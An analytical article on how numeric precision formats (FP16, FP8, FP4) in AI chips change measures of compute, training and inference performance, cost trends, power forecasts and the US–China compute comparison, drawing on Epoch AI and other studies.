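When a model with 30 billion weights generates text on one H100, the chip produces the next token by reading every weight once and doing one multiplication and one addition with it for each request it is handling. In a 16-bit format the weights fill 60 gigabytes, which take 18.2 milliseconds to read at 3.3 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for one request takes 0.06 milliseconds at 990 trillion operations per second. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, assuming peak speeds, complete overlap of reading and arithmetic, and no memory traffic except the weights.

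| Requests at once | Weights stored in | Arithmetic in | Reading (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 bits | 16 bits | 18.2 | 0.06 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 8 bits | 8 bits | 9.1 | 0.03 | 9.1 |
| 300 | 16 bits | 16 bits | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 300 | 16 bits | 8 bits | 18.2 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| 300 | 8 bits | 8 bits | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1,200 | 16 bits | 16 bits | 18.2 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
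| 1,200 | 8 bits | 16 bits | 9.1 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| 1,200 | 8 bits | 8 bits | 9.1 | 36.4 | 36.4 |

With one request, 8-bit weights double the speed only because there are fewer bytes to read. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time in either format. With 300 requests, faster arithmetic alone doesn't help, because if the weights stay in 16 bits, the units finish early and sit idle for half of each step. With 1,200 requests, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so smaller weights help only if the arithmetic also moves to 8 bits.

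The H100 needs about 300 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic units busy with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because moving to 8 bits doubles both the arithmetic speed and the number of weights read per second. On Blackwell Ultra, going from 8 to 4 bits triples the peak arithmetic speed but only doubles the number of weights read per second, so the chip needs 1.5 times as many requests to stay busy. Peak throughput is a poor predictor of inference performance, and Epoch AI now has a separate Inference Performance Index.

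Kumar and colleagues note that training is usually limited by arithmetic, because each weight is used for many tokens at once. Nemotron 3 Super, for example, was trained on about 25 million tokens per step. Most of the benefit of a smaller format in training therefore comes from faster multiplication.

Training in 4 bits also saves little memory capacity. Nvidia's 4-bit method keeps the master weight, its gradient and the optimizer's two running averages in FP32, which takes 16 bytes per parameter. An 8-bit working copy of the weight adds one byte, and an NVFP4 copy adds a little over half a byte. Going from 8 to 4 bits therefore cuts the total by only about 3%, excluding activations.

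### How quickly developers adopt a format

In May 2025, Epoch AI published a study of how long new formats take to spread. Epoch searched the technical reports and code of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 for signs of the training format, then used a language model, GPT-4.1, to label the format from the relevant passages. This identified the format for 272 models. Epoch checked the method against 194 hand-assigned labels and found 8 errors (about 4%). A larger set of more than 1,500 models, 570 of them with an identified format, showed very similar trends.

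FP16 and BF16 both gained early users within two years, reached half of new models by about the third year, and became the default within five. Epoch concluded that FP8 could become the standard by around 2028 if it followed the same pattern, and 4-bit training might come later.

Other evidence suggests FP8 adoption was already further along. Four months after Epoch's study, Agrusa and colleagues described FP8 training as "now widely adopted". Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* uses 8-bit operations as its common measure of computing capacity, although that capacity is used to run finished models as well as to train new ones.

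The two accounts differ less than they appear to. If a format takes five years to become the default and FP8 becomes the default in 2028, the shift to it began in about 2023. Half of new models would then be using FP8 by about 2026, so fairly wide use in late 2025 would be only slightly early.

Missing data could explain the rest. Epoch could not identify the format of 565 models, about two-thirds of the total, and says many recent high-profile models are among them. It also found that models that adopt new formats early tend to be among those trained with the most compute. So the models most likely to use FP8 first are also those whose developers publish the least.

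An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose developers release 40 notable models in a year, 10 of them from leading labs. The leading labs train 8 of their 10 models in FP8 but disclose the format of only one, an FP8 model. Other developers train 3 of their 30 models in FP8 and disclose the formats of 20, including 2 of the FP8 models. FP8 would then account for 3 of the 21 models with disclosed formats, or 14%, when its true share of all 40 is 28%. If the leading labs' models also used 90% of the training compute, spread evenly among them, FP8 would account for more than 70% of the compute. A count of models and a statement about what major labs do can therefore give very different impressions even when both are accurate.

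Disclosure remains poor, and Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of the training hardware for at least 40% of top models. When a developer doesn't state a model's number format, the training hardware is one clue to it.

Four-bit training is at a much earlier stage. If its adoption began with Nvidia's 2025 paper and follows the pattern Epoch found, half of new models would use it by about 2028, and it would be the default by about 2030. However, that pattern is based on only two formats, both 16-bit. BF16 was easy to adopt because it needs no loss scaling, whereas Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, needs new chips, special rounding and a choice of which layers to leave in higher precision.

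## How the choice of format changes compute measures and forecasts

Developers and analysts usually give the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations it took. A 4-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one, so moving to a smaller format raises the total a given set of chips can deliver.

According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in a 16-bit format with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 16,000 H100s for 72 days. Those chips could have done about 10²⁶ operations in that time at their 16-bit peak, so utilization was about 40%. In FP8, at the same utilization, they would have done 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 72 days or finished the original run in 36 days. A reader therefore couldn't tell from a published total of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP whether the developer had used twice as many chips or switched from a 16-bit format to FP8.

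Equal totals don't guarantee equally good models either, since lowering precision acts much like removing parameters.

### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

To add up the capacity of different chips, Epoch uses a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip's value in H100e is its peak dense 8-bit throughput divided by that of an H100. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

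Epoch AI chose the H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a count of familiar chips is easier to grasp than operations per second. It chose 8 bits because it believes 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference and for training at major labs. It calls the result an imperfect proxy for real performance.

Total processing performance (TPP) is peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the format. An H100 does 990 trillion operations per second in 16 bits and 1,980 trillion in 8 bits. Its TPP is 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second in both cases, so a format that halves the bits and doubles the speed leaves TPP unchanged.

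The table compares the H100 with the GB300, the version of Blackwell Ultra that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. Speeds are peak rates for dense calculations, in trillions of operations per second.

| Measure | H100 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 990 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit operations (H100e) | 1,980 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit operations | – | 15,000 | – |
| TPP from the 16-bit or 8-bit peak | 15,840 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
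| TPP from each chip's highest value | 15,840 | 60,000 | 3.8 |

Epoch says the choice between these measures usually doesn't matter, because halving the bits tends to double peak speed. This is true of the GB300 down to 8 bits, but its 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak, so its TPP depends on which format the analyst picks.

According to Nvidia's specifications, one Rubin GPU is worth about 4 H100s in 16-bit formats and nearly 9 in FP8. A developer who still trains in BF16 would therefore get less than half the capacity that the FP8-based H100-equivalent (H100e) figure suggests.

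### Growth in supercomputers

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues measured the growth of the largest AI computing clusters in 16-bit operations. They collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold a year.

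The 1.6-fold gain per chip is well above the 36% a year that Epoch found for 16-bit performance in general. The paper attributes the difference to chip selection, since large clusters use leading chips while the general trend averages over many others. A change of format can't explain the difference, because the measure stays at 16 bits throughout.

Pilz and colleagues considered using each system's highest speed in any format from 8 to 32 bits, but decided against it for two reasons. Many systems from the early 2020s could do 8-bit arithmetic long before developers commonly trained with it, so their highest speeds would overstate how useful they were. A forecast from such a series would also assume that precision keeps falling. The researchers say they are unsure when 8-bit training became widespread.

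The two series grew at similar rates, probably because the A100, which dominated the middle of the period, already ran INT8 at twice its 16-bit speed, as the H100 did later. A series that followed actual use, with 16-bit figures at the start and 8-bit figures at the end, would grow faster. Spread over six years, the extra doubling would raise the annual growth factor by about 12%, from 2.5 to roughly 2.8.

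The paper projects that the leading system in June 2030 will have a 16-bit peak of 2 × 10²² operations per second. The same machine would reach 4 × 10²² in 8 bits and, if its chips had the GB300's ratio of 4-bit to 16-bit throughput, 1.2 × 10²³ in 4 bits. Forecasts for the same hardware can therefore differ sixfold depending on the number format.

### Performance per dollar

In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar spent on AI chips had grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. The estimate covers 24 chips. For each quarter, it divides the combined TPP of all chips sold by the inflation-adjusted total spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

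TPP suits this purpose because it removes most of the effect of smaller formats. A buyer who replaced an A100 running in 16 bits with a GB300 running in 8 would get 16 times as many operations per second. The GB300's TPP, calculated from its 8-bit peak, is 8 times the A100's. The remaining factor of two comes from the change of format.

Epoch doesn't specify which format it used for the GB300's TPP, but its other figures suggest it used the 4-bit peak. It gives the GB300 2.33 times the performance per dollar of a $26,000 H100, and the slightly older GB200 1.76 times. The GB200's TPP is the same in 8 and 4 bits, so its implied price is about $37,000 with either format. The GB300's implied price is about $28,000 if Epoch used the 8-bit peak and about $42,000 if it used the 4-bit peak. The higher price is much more plausible for a newer chip that Nvidia says has 1.5 times Blackwell's 4-bit performance,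 as DataCenterNews reports.

A comparison with the P100, a chip from 2016, supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the P100's performance. The ratio of their TPPs is about 180 using the GB300's 4-bit peak and 120 using its 8-bit peak.

The choice of format affects the trend because the GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending by the end of 2025. Refitting the trend to Epoch's quarterly figures reproduces the 49% annual growth. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit peak, with everything else unchanged, lowers growth to about 40% a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 years to about 2. The lower figure is still within Epoch's range, but it is the better guide for someone who doesn't use 4-bit arithmetic.

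Prices are another source of uncertainty. Epoch counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, but the prices it uses for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's large margin. A shift in spending toward Google's chips would therefore raise measured performance per dollar even if no chip improved.

### Forecasts of training runs and power

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible and that electrical power was the most likely constraint. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which required a 27-megawatt cluster.

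Epoch did not expect power to rise 5,000-fold, because it assumed three offsetting gains:

- Chips would become 4 times as energy-efficient, continuing a trend of 28% a year.
- A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training would double efficiency again.
- Runs would last 3 times as long, which spreads the energy over more time.

Together these reduce the power required by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. Without the switch to 8 bits, the reduction is only 12-fold and the run would need about 11 gigawatts. Epoch's best guess was that the best-supplied US company could gather about 8 gigawatts for one run by linking several data centres, which is enough for the 8-bit run but not the 16-bit one. By the same arithmetic, 8 gigawatts would support a 16-bit run of about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

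DeepSeek trained a large model in FP8 within months of the forecast, which supports the 8-bit assumption. Four-bit training could lower the power requirement further. If it ran 1.4 times as fast as 8-bit training for the same power, as roughly estimated for Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model, the 2030 run would need about 4 gigawatts.

Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, later forecast that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. They divided growth in training compute by growth in energy efficiency and in the length of runs. Epoch's summary lists lower precision as a likely further source of efficiency but, unlike the 2024 report, does not give it a separate multiplier.

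If the efficiency trend leaves out format changes entirely, and halving the number of bits once doubles efficiency, the range would fall to 2 to 8 gigawatts. That correction is too large for the low end, which is consistent with the historical 2.2-fold annual growth in the power of training clusters. That growth already reflects any energy developers saved by changing formats, and extending it to 2030 assumes that similar savings continue.

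### Counting the same gain twice

The following example starts from a chip running in 8 bits and projects its peak throughput six years ahead, to show how much the treatment of formats can change a projection.

| Assumption | Gain in six years | Bits per number at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-format trend of 36% a year | 6.3x | 8 |
| The same trend plus one halving of the bits | 12.7x | 4 |
| Formats continue to supply half of the logarithmic growth | 40x | about 1.3 |

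The last row assumes that tensor cores and smaller formats together continue to account for about half of the doublings, as they did in the past. Formats would then have to contribute another 6.3x. If speed rises in inverse proportion to the number of bits, a chip that runs in 8 bits would have to go down to about 1.3 bits per number. A chip that already runs in 4 bits would need less than one bit per number, which is impossible.

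The middle row is the most defensible of the three, because Nvidia has already trained large models in 4 bits. It is still a projection of peak throughput, and training would speed up less than peak throughput does.

A forecaster double counts by starting with a growth rate that already includes gains from smaller formats and then adding a separate gain for the next one. For example, Nvidia's thousandfold improvement in inference over a decade equals about 63x in six years and includes gains from simpler number formats. Multiplying that by two for a move to 4 bits would give 126x and count part of the effect twice.

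The 2024 scaling forecast takes a fourfold efficiency gain from a 28% annual trend and multiplies it by two for FP8. This is sound if the trend measures chips in one format. If half of the trend's logarithmic growth had come from smaller formats, the factor of two would count that gain twice, and the training run would need about 11 gigawatts instead of 6.

Capacity figures in H100e can also lead to double counting. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100e, or a peak of about 3 × 10²¹ operations per second in 8 bits and half that in 16 bits. Doubling the 8-bit figure because developers are moving to FP8 would count the gain from that format twice.

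### The US–China compute ratio

In one debate over export policy, the choice of format more than doubles the headline number. In late 2025 the US government was deciding whether to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. US export controls set thresholds in TPP, and both chips exceeded them almost tenfold. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, opposed large sales, arguing that they would erode the American lead in computing capacity.

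IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that, with no exports or smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. The lower figure counts Blackwell chips in FP8 and the higher one counts them in FP4. Switching to FP4 triples the speed of the B300, a Blackwell chip, while Huawei's chips and Nvidia's older ones don't speed up because they can't do 4-bit arithmetic. If all US capacity had tripled, the ratio would have risen from 21 to 63, so the estimate apparently applies the full FP4 speedup to only part of that capacity.

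The format also changes how the H200 compares with the B300 on processing speed per dollar. The H200 offers about 70% as much as the B300 when both run in FP8, but about 23% when the B300 runs in FP4 and the H200 stays in FP8.

IFP mostly used FP8, arguing that few developers were yet training in FP4 and that an H200 can get some of FP4's benefit by storing weights in FP4 and calculating in FP8. For training, the case for the higher ratio has since become stronger, because Nvidia has trained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly in 4 bits. But 49 is still best read as the ratio if American developers use FP4 wherever they can, and 21 as the ratio if they don't use it at all.

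### Measuring inference separately

Peak operations are least reliable as a measure of performance for inference, because memory often limits it. IFP estimated that the H200 and the Blackwell-based B300 offer similar memory bandwidth per dollar, which doesn't depend on the number format. It therefore expected the two chips to be nearly equally cost-effective for many inference workloads, with the B300 having an advantage of up to 5x on the workloads that suit it best.

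Measured differences between individual chips can be far larger. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that the GB300 achieved up to 65 times the performance of a well-optimised H100 system when both used FP8, although its peak 8-bit throughput is only 2.5 times as high. Faster memory and the fast links among the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack help explain the gap. The 65-fold figure is a best case and doesn't account for price, which is partly why it is so far from IFP's estimates.

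The GB300's best result rose from 65x to 100x when it used FP4. This is a gain of about 1.5x from a format that triples the chip's peak throughput, although the two results may come from different operating conditions.

Even a single system's inference speed varies with the number of requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform from MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the platform produced about 48,900 tokens per second in total, or 32 per user. With five, it produced about 800 in total, or 161 per user. Total output differed by a factor of 61, although the platform's peak throughput was the same.

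Epoch responded to the problem in November 2026 with the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as operations per second. Nexithon Technologies notes that the index uses the GB300 as its reference chip. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), who introduced the index in the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, wrote that inference performance can improve much more than raw computing speed suggests.

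Combining the index with chip sales data changes the estimated growth of the world's AI capacity. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out multi-step tasks, rose 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. H100e totals do not reflect that improvement, but they remain a reasonable measure for training, where arithmetic is more often the bottleneck.
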